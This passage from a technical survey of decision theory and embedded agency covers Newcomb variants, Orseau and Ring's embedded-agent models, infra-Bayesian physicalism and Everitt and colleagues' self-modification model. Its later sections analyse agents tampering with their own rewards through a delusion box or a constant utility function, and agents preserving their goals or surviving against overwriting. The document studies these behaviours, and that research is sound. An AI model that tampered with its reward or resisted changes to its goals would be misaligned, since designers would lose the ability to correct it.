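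A second way to extend CDT avoids this by keeping the interventions in force for the whole calculation, so that the agent's planned actions never become evidence. The values would then be $500,000 and $501,000 again, and the agent would take both boxes. Proposition 7 does not rule out this extension, because the proposition concerns only the next percept.

Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* discusses a similar result about single choices. In one version of CDT, the agent uses its credence that a state would obtain if it performed the act. Suppose the agent instead uses the credence it would have in that conditional after learning that it had performed the act. Once the act has happened, "if I did this, the state would obtain" is true exactly when the state obtains. The new credence therefore equals the conditional probability of the state given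 the act, and the agent chooses as EDT recommends.

The choice between extensions matters in a problem that Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* adapts from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if it expected the agent to take both. After choosing but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was correct. Betting that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, and at the start the agent thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely.

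One-boxing and then betting against the predictor guarantees a gain of $25, while two-boxing and then betting on the predictor guarantees a loss of $15. A causal agent can reach three results, depending on how it plans.

| How the causal agent plans | What it does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a whole plan, keeping its initial beliefs about the box | Takes both boxes, bets against the predictor | −$45 |
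| Chooses the boxes by its initial beliefs, predicting how it will bet | Takes both boxes, bets on the predictor | −$15 |
| Uses the sequential causal recursion, with all money paid at the end | Takes one box, bets on the predictor | $55 |

The second row shows the usual reading of CDT. The agent foresees that it will bet on the predictor, since by then it will treat its choice of boxes as evidence. Given that bet, its initial beliefs value one-boxing at −$25 and two-boxing at −$15, so it two-boxes and accepts a certain loss when a certain gain was available. Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, concludes that CDT is wrong because it treats the evidence an act provides as irrelevant before the choice and relevant afterwards. The recursion avoids the loss only because it already treats the first choice as evidence when it values the later payment.

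Spencer does not think the loss shows irrationality, and compares the agent's earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, discusses a close variant and agrees that CDT can recommend different acts depending on whether one models the two choices as one problem or two. Schwarz does not consider this a flaw, because an agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like someone else's. If Schwarz is right, a causal theory should evaluate whole plans only if the agent can bind itself to one.

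### Paying for a contract

In *Newcomb with precommitment*, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a binding contract that charges it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Taking the second box gains $1,000, so an agent that has signed is $1,000 better off taking only one.

Suppose first that the agent can sign before the predictor makes its prediction. The predictor then expects a signer to take one box, and fills the opaque box. The causal agent compares

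- signing and one-boxing: 1,000,000 − 300,000 = $700,000
- signing and two-boxing: 1,001,000 − 2,000 − 300,000 = $699,000
- refusing and one-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000
- refusing and two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $501,000

It signs and takes one box. Both evidential agents refuse, because they would take one box anyway and expect $990,000 without the contract.

If the prediction has already happened, signing cannot affect the contents of the box. With an even chance that the box is full, the causal agent values signing and one-boxing at 500,000 − 300,000 = $200,000 and refusing and two-boxing at $501,000, so it refuses. The difference is $301,000 whatever probability it gives to a full box, because signing and one-boxing would mean paying $300,000 for the contract and giving up the $1,000 in the second box.

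The calculation before the prediction does depend on that probability. If the agent thinks the box will be full with probability p when it does not sign, refusing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it signs only if p is below 0.699. The paper sets p at one half, which is high for an agent that knows it would otherwise take both boxes. An agent that expected the predictor to foresee this would set p at 0.01, value refusing at $11,000, and pay up to $989,000 for the contract, compared with $499,000 when p is one half.

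### Paying not to look

*Newcomb with looking* is a problem for the evidential agents instead. The agent may look into the opaque box for free before it chooses. Everitt and colleagues calculate the dollar value of each of the six policies for a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
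| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The causal agent takes both boxes either way, so it is indifferent to looking. The policy-evidential agent assigns its highest value to two policies, one of which involves looking, but it would not carry that one out. Once it has seen the million, taking one box gives it no new evidence, and taking both pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it sees that the box is empty, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing. Looking therefore leads to two-boxing, and both evidential agents choose not to look.

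Both evidential agents would pay to avoid seeing what is in the box. The action-evidential agent expects to take both boxes if it looks, and values looking at $501,000, so it would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box closed. The policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000, because even before looking it counts its later two-boxing as evidence that the box is empty.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent from the start. EDT again recommends two-boxing. The paper contrasts EDT with *functional decision theory*, under which the agent chooses a decision rule without first conditioning on what it has seen, much as in UDT. Such an agent takes one box even when it can see the million, so it has no reason to avoid looking.

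Spencer gives another example, in which a causal agent gives up money to avoid its own later choice. The agent can take $35 now or enter a second room, where it can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes. If a reliable predictor expected it to take a particular box, that box is empty and the other contains $100. If the predictor expected it to take the envelope, each box contains $50. Whatever the agent believes, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, which is better than the envelope. A causal agent therefore knows that in the second room it would take a box and probably find it empty, so it takes the $35, even though it could enter the room and take the $40. Spencer considers this example, unlike the betting problem, a decisive objection to CDT, because a rational agent should never need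 protection from its own future choices.

### The parasite and the doctor

In the *sequential toxoplasmosis problem*, the agent carries the parasite with probability 0.5. It can first see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and cures any infection. If it doesn't see the doctor, it meets a kitten if it is healthy. If it is infected, it falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and meets a kitten with probability 0.2. As before, illness lowers utility by 10, petting the kitten raises it by 1, and the probability of petting is 0.8 for infected agents and 0.2 for healthy ones.

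| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Skip the doctor, pet the kitten | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.40 |
| Skip the doctor, don't pet | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5.00 |

The action-evidential agent reasons as follows. Without the doctor it has a 0.4 chance of falling ill at once and a 0.6 chance of meeting a kitten. If it meets one and leaves it alone, the probability that it is infected falls to 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

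0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.29

which is worse than the doctor's fee. The causal agent also goes. The policy-evidential agent stays at home, and Everitt and colleagues explain that it takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence, from the very beginning, that it is healthy.

The formula does not quite match this explanation. Policy-evidential theory conditions on histories in which every action agrees with the policy. An agent that falls ill immediately never meets a kitten, so its history agrees with a policy of not petting kittens even if the agent would have petted one. The model adds an action with no effect after the illness so that all histories have the same length. Each of the action's two options has probability 0.5. Only half of the histories with immediate illness then agree with the policy, so the formula gives illness less weight.

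Let d be the probability of the empty option that the policy names. Skipping the doctor and not petting is then worth

−10 × (0.4d + 0.02) / (0.4d + 0.42)

At d = 0.5 this is the −3.55 in the table. Removing the empty action amounts to setting d = 1, which makes the value −5.12, and the agent then sees the doctor. It stays at home only if d is below about 0.62, so whether it seeks treatment depends on a number attached to a meaningless action.

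Everitt and colleagues also consider whether the agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something improbable whenever it rained. They reply that most such plans are not time-consistent, because once it rained the agent would usually prefer some other action. That reply does not cover cases where the agent is indifferent between actions. If sick agents chose one of the empty options with probability only 0.1, the agent could plan to choose that one, and the value of skipping the doctor would rise to about −1.3.

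One could repair the theory by treating the agent's disposition towards kittens as evidence whether or not the agent meets one. The plan not to pet would then lower the probability of infection to 0.2, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. This repair fits the paper's explanation, but the model must represent what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

### Does winning settle the matter?

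Everitt and colleagues ran all three theories on five problems. The last column gives the choice that they count as winning.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal | Winning choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Newcomb with precommitment | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box | Refuse, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent, both boxes | Indifferent, one box |
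| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet | Doctor, pet |

They define this standard as getting the most utility, and every theory fails it on at least one problem. They conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer. Their verdict on the action-evidential agent in the last problem is harsh. This agent would leave a kitten alone, but it goes to the doctor, and in the formal version an agent that has seen the doctor never meets a kitten. It therefore gets exactly the same utility as the causal agent.

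A deeper difficulty is that the standard relies on different comparisons in different problems. One-boxing wins in Newcomb's problem if we compare one-boxers with two-boxers, who tend to face boxes with different contents. Petting wins in the toxoplasmosis problem if we hold the agent's infection fixed. If we compared groups in the toxoplasmosis problem too, those who leave the kitten alone would do better, averaging −2 against −7 for those who pet it. And if we held the contents of the box fixed in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing would win by $1,000.

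The two problems can have the same probabilities and utilities. Suppose a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time fines an agent 10 units if it expects the agent to take both boxes, the second box contains 1 unit, and there is an even chance of a fine. The numbers then match those in the toxoplasmosis problem, with the fine in place of the parasite and taking the second box in place of petting the kitten. The winning choices are to leave the second box but pet the kitten. A theory that uses only this model's probabilities, utilities and causal arrows must recommend the same thing in both problems, so it cannot recommend the winning choice in both.

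Causal theorists reject the comparison between groups. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz points out that the predictor gives evidential agents better options. They choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while causal agents choose between nothing and $1,000. Elsewhere Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu while supporters of EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. The analogy is imperfect, because the host rewards people for the theory they endorse, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice it expects. But it shows that comparing results is informative only once we have decided which differences between the agents' situations to count.

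Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, tries to compare causal and evidential agents fairly by distinguishing gains due to their opportunities from gains due to their decisions. He presents a case in which, he argues, evidential agents end up poorer than causal agents despite having the same opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that the example can be read as four different decision problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes success seriously as a standard but denies that it vindicates EDT, because the advantage evidential agents have in Newcomb's problem does not carry over to other problems.

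The standard is clearer when applied to a designer who must choose an agent's program. Installing a one-boxing program changes what a predictor will expect, but installing a program that avoids kittens does not change whether the agent has the parasite. The designer would therefore want an agent that takes one box and pets the kitten, which are the two winning choices. MacDermott and colleagues draw graphs that can represent this difference by adding a separate node for the agent's decision rule, with an arrow from the rule to the way the predictor makes its prediction. Changing the rule changes the prediction, while changing only the final act does not. For the parasite, any arrow would lead from the infection to the rule, so changing the rule would not affect the infection.

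### Copies of the agent

Everitt and colleagues admit that their causal graphs leave out the logical link between an agent and an opponent running the same source code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) says that graphical models could plausibly capture such problems, but that it was not yet obvious how.

MacDermott and colleagues give two graphs for the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the first, the shared source code is a common cause of two compiled policies, one for each twin. Intervening on the agent's policy alters only one physical copy, so the other twin is unaffected and CDT recommends defecting. In the second graph, intervening changes what the code compiles to wherever it runs, so the twin's policy changes too and functional decision theory recommends cooperating. EDT recommends cooperating in either graph, because the agent's cooperation is evidence that the twin will also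 cooperate.

The second graph represents the logical link because the modeller has drawn an arrow for it. Drawing the arrow is easy when the two programs are identical. If they are merely similar, or if one is a simplified simulation of the other, the modeller has to work out how changing one program's output would affect the other's, and the graph gives no method for this.

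## Placing the agent's program inside the environment

In a causal graph, an agent's program is at most a node that the modeller draws. Another approach is to write the program into the environment as a string of bits, so that any change to those bits changes the agent. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) does this in stages. At first only the agent can rewrite the program, then the environment can too, and finally the environment runs it.

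### An agent that names its next program

The starting point is *bounded optimality*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1995. The candidates are all the programs that could run on a particular machine. At each step the program runs for a fixed time, say a hundredth of a second, and if it has not produced an action by then, the machine performs a default action. The best program is the one with the highest average utility over a range of environments.

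Orseau and Ring add self-modification. At each step the program π outputs an action a and the program n that will run at the next step, within fixed limits on computing time and memory. Write ρ for the designer's probabilities about the environment. The value of running π after a history h is then

V(π, h) = Σₐₙ π(a, n | last percept) × Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) × [γₜ × u(hae) + V(n, hae)]

The first sum averages over everything the program might output, and the second over the percepts that might follow. For each combination, the equation adds the utility of the new history to the value of running the new program from there. The weight γₜ sets how much step t counts, and the weights add up to 1 over the agent's whole future.

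The program receives only the last percept. To keep information for longer, it has to write that information into the next program, so in this model even ordinary learning is a form of self-modification.

Unlike Bellman's equation, which takes a maximum at every history, this equation only takes averages. The only maximization happens at the start, when the designer picks the initial program with the highest value. The agent acts many times, but the designer chooses its whole policy in one step, including any rewriting that the policy will later do.

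This model still draws a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. The environment's responses depend on the agent's actions and never on its program, and the agent's choice is whatever the program outputs. The best program is computable, because it has to run within the limits. But if ρ covers every computable environment, as AIXI's beliefs do, no computer can calculate the values that the designer needs to compare to find it.

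### When the environment can read the program

In 2011 the same two researchers had asked what happens when the environment can read the agent's program but not alter it. They assumed the program runs on an imaginary device with unlimited computing power. If the environment could not read the program, such an agent would never need to make itself simpler, because whenever a simple program would do better, the agent could perform that program's actions and keep its own code.

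Their *Simpleton Gambit* removes this option. A scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you forever happy, all-knowing or immortal, but as intelligent as a stone. For a program, accepting means replacing itself with one that always performs the same action. A program that only imitates the simpleton doesn't get the benefit, because the benefit depends on its code.

Consider an agent that seeks reward, with a maximum of 1 per step. Let p be its probability that the offer is genuine, and r the average reward it would get by refusing a genuine offer. Accepting gives an expected reward of at least p per step, even if a false offer yields nothing. Refusing gives at most (1 − p) + pr, even if the agent would earn the maximum whenever the offer is false. The agent therefore accepts whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This bound is two thirds when r is 0.5 and about 0.91 when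 r is 0.9.

Other kinds of agent value other things, so the offer has to change to suit them.

| Agent | What it values | Response to the gambit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward from the environment | Accepts once confident enough that the offer is genuine |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, preferably soon | Accepts if it finds no other way to reach the goal |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Accepts if it would otherwise learn almost nothing more |
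| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next percept | Accepts if it already knows the environment; unclear if it is still learning |
| Survival | Keeping its original program | Refuses |

It is unclear whether the learning prediction-seeker would accept, because it would eventually predict well without the operation and may already do so by the time it is sure that the offer is genuine. The survival agent refuses because accepting would destroy the only thing it values. The 2011 paper gives informal arguments for these results, not full proofs.

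The gambit also undermines a standard test of learning, which compares a learner with an agent that knows the true environment and shares the learner's history. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton at the first step, the informed agent has to do so too. Both then perform the same action forever, so the learner counts as having made no mistakes. The two researchers found no satisfactory replacement for the test. If the learner is held responsible for what it does after the modification, no reward-seeking agent is optimal everywhere, because one that always refuses the offer loses out when it is genuine, and one that accepts may have been deceived.

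### When the environment can change the program

In a *space-embedded* model the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. The current program π proposes a next program x, and the environment determines which program n the agent actually gets. Actions and percepts no longer need symbols of their own, because the environment can read an action from the bits of x and write a percept into the bits of n. The value equation becomes

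V(π, h) = Σₓ π(x) × Σₙ ρ(n | h′) × [γₜ × u(h′n) + V(n, h′)]

where h is the record of past programs and proposals, and h′ is that record with π and x added. The agent's future now depends on n, the program it gets, and no longer on x, the one it wanted.

Suppose the robot in the irradiated building works for ten steps that all count equally. Cleaning a safe room is worth 0.5 and cleaning an irradiated one is worth 1, but each step in an irradiated room has a 0.6 chance of corrupting the robot's program, after which it earns nothing. If the next program is always the one the robot names, the calculation cannot include this damage, and a program that always cleans irradiated rooms appears to be worth 10. In the space-embedded model, the same program is worth 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.67. The best program stays in safe rooms for nine steps and enters an irradiated room on the last, for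 a total of 5.5.

The changes can also be beneficial. For example, a space-embedded agent can predict that engineers will give it new sensors or faster code. The Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so is worthwhile. Orseau and Ring point out that neither it nor AIXI can predict such changes by engineers, even in principle.

An environment with access to the agent's code can also base rewards on that code. For any reward-seeking agent π, there is an environment that gives π a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent a reward of 1. It can do this by comparing the program it finds with a stored copy of π's initial program. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

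Ordinary environments can also contain traps, such as two doors, one leading to lasting reward and the other to nothing. But any agent that picks the right door gets the reward, whatever its program. In the discriminating environment, nothing π does will help, even though another agent could behave identically and receive the maximum reward. This violates the *fairness assumption* that outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on how it reaches its decisions. A designer can still choose the program that does best on average. An environment that singles out one program has to contain a description of it, so if simpler environments get more weight, each such environment gets little weight unless the program is very short.

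In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) let the environment alter the agent's memory and find that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. Randomizing also helped the absent-minded driver, who faced a similar memory problem.

An agent also faces different risks when its program can be altered. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study agents that can falsify their own percepts using a *delusion box*, which represents any means of doing so, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards. A reward-seeking agent whose program is safe from alteration sets its reward to the maximum and leaves it there. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also give themselves the percepts they want. The knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the world because it learns nothing from percepts it has made itself.

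When the environment can overwrite its program, the deluded reward-seeker gets the maximum reward at every step only while that program survives, so its best behaviour is exactly that of a survival agent. This argument assumes that the agent can still see the true percepts and that the only program that could replace its own is a simpleton. The prediction-seeker is worse off because it has to blind itself to make its percepts predictable, and then it cannot see threats coming. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The Simpleton Gambit counts against this conclusion, because the same agent would give up its intelligence if that were the only way to keep receiving percepts it could not predict.

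Space embedding leaves the device that runs the agent's program outside the environment. This device, possibly with infinite computing power, returns the result at once, and nothing in the environment can slow or damage it. The agent's choice is still the program's output, although the environment may disregard it. Without a limit on computing time, the best program may be uncomputable, as AIXI is.

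### When the environment runs the program

In the *space-time-embedded* model the environment does the computing too. The program's output x is then one more event in the environment, with a probability that ρ supplies. Each round consists of two such events, the output and the arrival of the next program, and Orseau and Ring merge them into one. That leaves

V(h) = Σₙ ρ(n | h) × [γₜ × u(hn) + V(hn)]

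where h is the sequence of the agent's states so far and n is the next state. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most l bits, with the highest V(π₁).

The length limit l is necessary because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. It applies only to the initial program, and the agent may grow afterwards. The model needs no limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computing gets done. The agent may even improve the machine it runs on.

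The equation gives the expected utility of a sequence of states and contains no action, percept or policy. The only thing to optimize is the first state.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with an agent in a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. If l is 100, the designer can set the cells in a 10 × 10 square, which allows 2^100 initial patterns. The cells outside the square may start in any state. Utility is 1 at each step while a particular pattern, the agent's "heart", remains intact, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may enter the square and destroy the heart, so the best initial pattern is the one that keeps the heart intact for the most steps on average.

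Suppose that a bare heart lasts 40 steps on average, a heart behind a barrier lasts 300, and a heart attached to machinery that detects gliders and moves it out of their way lasts 2,000. The designer picks the machinery. At step 500 a glider approaches and the heart moves left. The equation contains only the probability of each next state and no comparison of options at step 500, so it doesn't represent the move as the agent's choice, though that is a natural way to describe it. Moving right may have probability 0, in which case the heart could have moved right only if the grid's rules had been violated or the grid had started from a different pattern.

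The model therefore describes a sequential process but optimizes a one-step decision, the choice of the initial program. It has no problem of dynamic consistency, because it never revises the designer's plan. A program that would later abandon a good course of action gets a lower score at the start. Orseau and Ring attribute "genuine choice" only to processes, such as programmers, that define the initial program. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

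That last point raises the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning again, this time about the designer. Suppose a universe is equally likely to be calm or full of gliders. A delicate heart would last 100 steps in a calm universe and none in the other, while an armoured heart would last 60 steps in either. If the designer's choice reveals nothing about the universe, the delicate heart has an expected life of 50 steps, so the armoured one is better. But suppose designers build delicate hearts 90 per cent of the time in calm universes and 10 per cent in the others. Then the universe is calm with probability 0.9 given that the designer builds a delicate heart, and that heart's expected life is 90 steps. The notation ρ(n | π₁) fits both calculations. Choosing between them requires specifying whether π₁ is an input from outside the universe or an event that the universe produced.

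The agent's boundary is also not fixed after the first step. The heart may drift from its original cells, and the designer may define later states to include the whole grid, for example to maximize the number of live cells. Orseau and Ring therefore describe the later states as a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function scores. The agent need not contain a representation of that function. They leave open what makes an agent the same agent over time and what it means for an agent to die.

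Whether a designer can compute the best program depends on ρ. If ρ is a known, computable law, the designer can calculate each program's value to any desired accuracy, because distant steps have little weight, and can compare all the programs, because there are finitely many. For all but the smallest agents, though, there are too many programs for this to be practical. If ρ covers every computable universe, the calculation is impossible. Orseau and Ring also admit that we know little about the right ρ for our own universe.

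They also concede that the equation makes it harder to reason about what a narrow AI system does, because it hides the exchange of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter grant that space-time embedding seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. *The World Is Bigger!*, in which the environment also runs the agent, keeps the agent's inputs and outputs explicit. It measures the complexity of the agent's behaviour by the length of the shortest program that reproduces that behaviour, with the environment as the programming language.

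### The agent as a computation

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, treats the agent as a computation that may run in one place, in several or nowhere. Its hypotheses are joint beliefs about what various programs output and how the state of the physical world depends on those outputs. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges a policy by the worst distribution in the set.

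A calculation called the *bridge transform* then derives which programs the physical world is running. If a program is running, a different output would have made the world different. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. Whichever it outputs, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1. The program may therefore have no effect on the lamp with probability up to 0.3, so it is running with probability at least 0.7. The transform never shows that a program is not running, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal that it is.

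The theory needs sets of distributions because an agent that is certain what a program outputs cannot ask how the world would change if the output were different. Applying the transform to ordinary probabilities would also imply that nearly every program is always running. The agent must also use these sets to leave its own behaviour open, which avoids the 0/0 that arises when it conditions on an action it is certain not to take.

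The theory answers the questions that space-time embedding leaves open. The agent is wherever the world runs its source code. Evaluating a policy means considering only the possibilities in which the agent's program follows that policy on every *real* history. A history is real if the world has computed the earlier decisions in it. Identical copies therefore act alike without the modeller having to draw an arrow. Under UDT, the agent would also be responsible for copies with fake memories. Kosoy excludes these copies because an agent cannot learn unless it can trust its memory, but regards the definition as tentative.

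The most serious objection is that the theory only allows values under which running more computations never makes things worse. If the agent could experience a red room or a green one, a world that runs both experiences must be at least as good as a world with only one, and a world with neither must be the worst. So no world can be worse than nothing, although people can easily imagine such worlds. Kosoy knows of no solution that avoids accepting something strange.

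The theory is also difficult to compute. Its basic version covers finite sets of programs and physical states, so a program with access to its own source code could in principle search through every policy. But ten programs with yes-or-no outputs have 1,024 possible combinations of outputs, and the bridge transform works with the 2^1024 possible sets of those combinations. There is also no obvious counterpart to AIXI.

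This theory can penalize a selfish agent, one that cares only about its own experiences, for modifying itself. If the agent has only one copy and rewrites it so that the world stops running its original program, its history ends there. The theory then assigns it the worst outcome that could have followed, however capable its successor is. An agent that values diamonds doesn't face this penalty, because its score depends on the computations that describe diamonds, and a successor with different code can produce diamonds just as well.

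## Self-modification as one of the agent's actions

An agent that is part of its environment may be able to rewrite its own goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions also pursue it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would then work against what it now cares about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists goal preservation among the common candidates for *convergent* goals, which are goals that help an agent achieve a very wide range of other goals.

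The argument assumes that the agent judges a change by its present goals and can predict how it would behave afterwards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, uses a formal model to show what happens when either assumption fails.

### Actions with two parts

Each action in this model combines a *world action*, such as a chess move, with a name for the policy that will choose the next action.

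The action contains a name instead of the policy itself because there are too many policies. A policy gives an action for every history, and histories include earlier actions. Suppose there are two world actions, two names and only one possible percept. Pairing the world actions with the names gives four actions, so there are four possible histories after the first step and 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a second action to them, but only two names. Adding a third name makes the shortage worse, because there are then six actions and 6⁶ = 46,656 assignments. Even infinitely many names would not be enough. Computer programs, for example, can all be listed in order, but no such list can contain every policy.

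Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent cannot switch to them. It can still choose the best policy if that policy has a name. Adding a name enlarges the set of actions and so changes what counts as a policy, but the paper proves that one can always add a name for a policy that is optimal in the enlarged set.

In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next *utility function*, and its next policy is the one that is best by that function. This is no more restrictive than choosing a policy directly, because in the standard model every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. One can therefore describe any change in behaviour as a change in goals.

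In this model, self-modification includes accidents. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its later policy. Ordinary learning is excluded, because a learning algorithm such as Q-learning follows a fixed rule that maps histories to actions, even though its response to a given situation changes with experience. Orseau and Ring's model did include ordinary learning.

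The main technical assumption is *modification-independence*. If two histories contain the same world actions and percepts, the agent must assign them the same utility and make the same predictions after them, even if it rewrote itself in only one of them. The environment can respond to what a rewritten agent does, but not to the rewriting itself. This rules out the Simpleton Gambit, in which the benefit depends on the agent's code.

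The assumption also means the utility function cannot penalize self-modification directly. A designer might want such a penalty, but it would also discourage useful changes, such as making the code faster without altering its behavior. Writing a penalty that allowed only the useful changes could be difficult.

### Three ways to value a change

Write u for the agent's present utility function and π for its present policy. Its action names a new utility function u′, a new policy π′, or both, since a new utility function brings a new policy with it. Let h′ be the history after the action and the next percept. The paper defines three kinds of agent by how they value an action:

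- *Hedonistic*: the expected value of u′(h′) + γV(π, h′), where later steps are also judged by whichever utility function is then in place
- *Ignorant*: the expected value of u(h′) + γV(π, h′)
- *Realistic*: the expected value of u(h′) + γV(π′, h′)

The formulas differ in which utility function the agent uses to evaluate the future and which policy it expects to follow. The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents use their current utility function throughout. The ignorant agent expects to keep following its current policy, while the realistic agent expects to follow the policy it selects.

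Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its utility is its latest reward. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The discount factor is 0.9, so a constant utility of x per step has a total discounted value of x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x. Without the change, the agent's utility is 0.6 per step. After the change, the agent would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and its utility under the original function would be only 0.1 per step, starting at the next step.

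The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step if it makes the change, which is worth 10, and 6 if it doesn't. The ignorant agent values both options at 6, because it expects to go on playing chess well and being judged by its rewards. The realistic agent knows that it would still earn 0.6 now but only 0.1 a step afterwards, which gives

0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5

| Agent | Goals that judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goals | Value of changing them |
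|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those in place at the time | Present | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | The one it names | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the realistic agent declines, and the ignorant agent is indifferent. Whatever the agent expected, the change lowers total utility from 6 to 1.5 under the original utility function, which the designer presumably wanted the agent to maximize.

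The realistic agent's loss comes entirely from later steps. With discount factor γ, the loss is (0.6 − 0.1) × γ/(1 − γ), which is 4.5 when γ is 0.9 and zero when γ is zero. In a one-step model, the realistic agent would also be indifferent to the change, because its successor would never act. The hedonistic agent would still prefer the change, since it compares 1 with 0.6. A one-step model can therefore show the danger of judging outcomes by new goals, but not the danger of failing to predict one's own later behaviour.

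The ignorant agent resembles the naive trader described earlier, which assumed it would follow its plan, and the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated trader. If the agents can change their policies but not their utility functions, the hedonistic agent behaves exactly like the ignorant one.

### The three theorems

Theorem 14 generalizes the hedonistic agent's choice. If the agent can give itself a utility function that always returns 1, a policy of doing so at every step has value 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Correctly predicting how its successors will behave isn't enough to protect the agent's original goal, because the agent will count whatever they do as perfect.

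After the change, the agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper leaves open which would happen.

According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent may or may not modify itself, because changing only the successor that any available policy names after one history doesn't change the value the agent calculates for that policy. The agent doesn't seek to harm itself, but it has no reason to avoid an action that would damage its circuits or install a worse program. Agents built on a dualistic model are typically ignorant, because in that model none of their actions can change how they choose.

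By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal under the realistic value function for its first utility function, u₁, then every later policy also chooses actions that are optimal by u₁, whatever percepts arrive. The agent may still modify itself, but only in ways that are no worse by u₁.

The proof is by induction. The first policy acts optimally by assumption. Suppose the policy in use at some step also acts optimally, and that it could name a successor that would choose a worse action after one possible percept. It could instead perform the same world action and name the first policy as its successor. By modification-independence, this changes neither the probabilities of the percepts nor the utility of any given course of events. The first policy would do at least as well as the flawed successor after every percept and strictly better after that one. Since the agent gives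 every percept positive probability, naming the flawed successor has strictly lower value, so an optimal policy would not name it. The next policy must therefore act optimally too.

As the paper acknowledges, it is nearly true by definition that realistic agents do well by their original goals, because the realistic value function measures how well they do by those goals. The theorem also shows that every successor such an agent might choose will act well.

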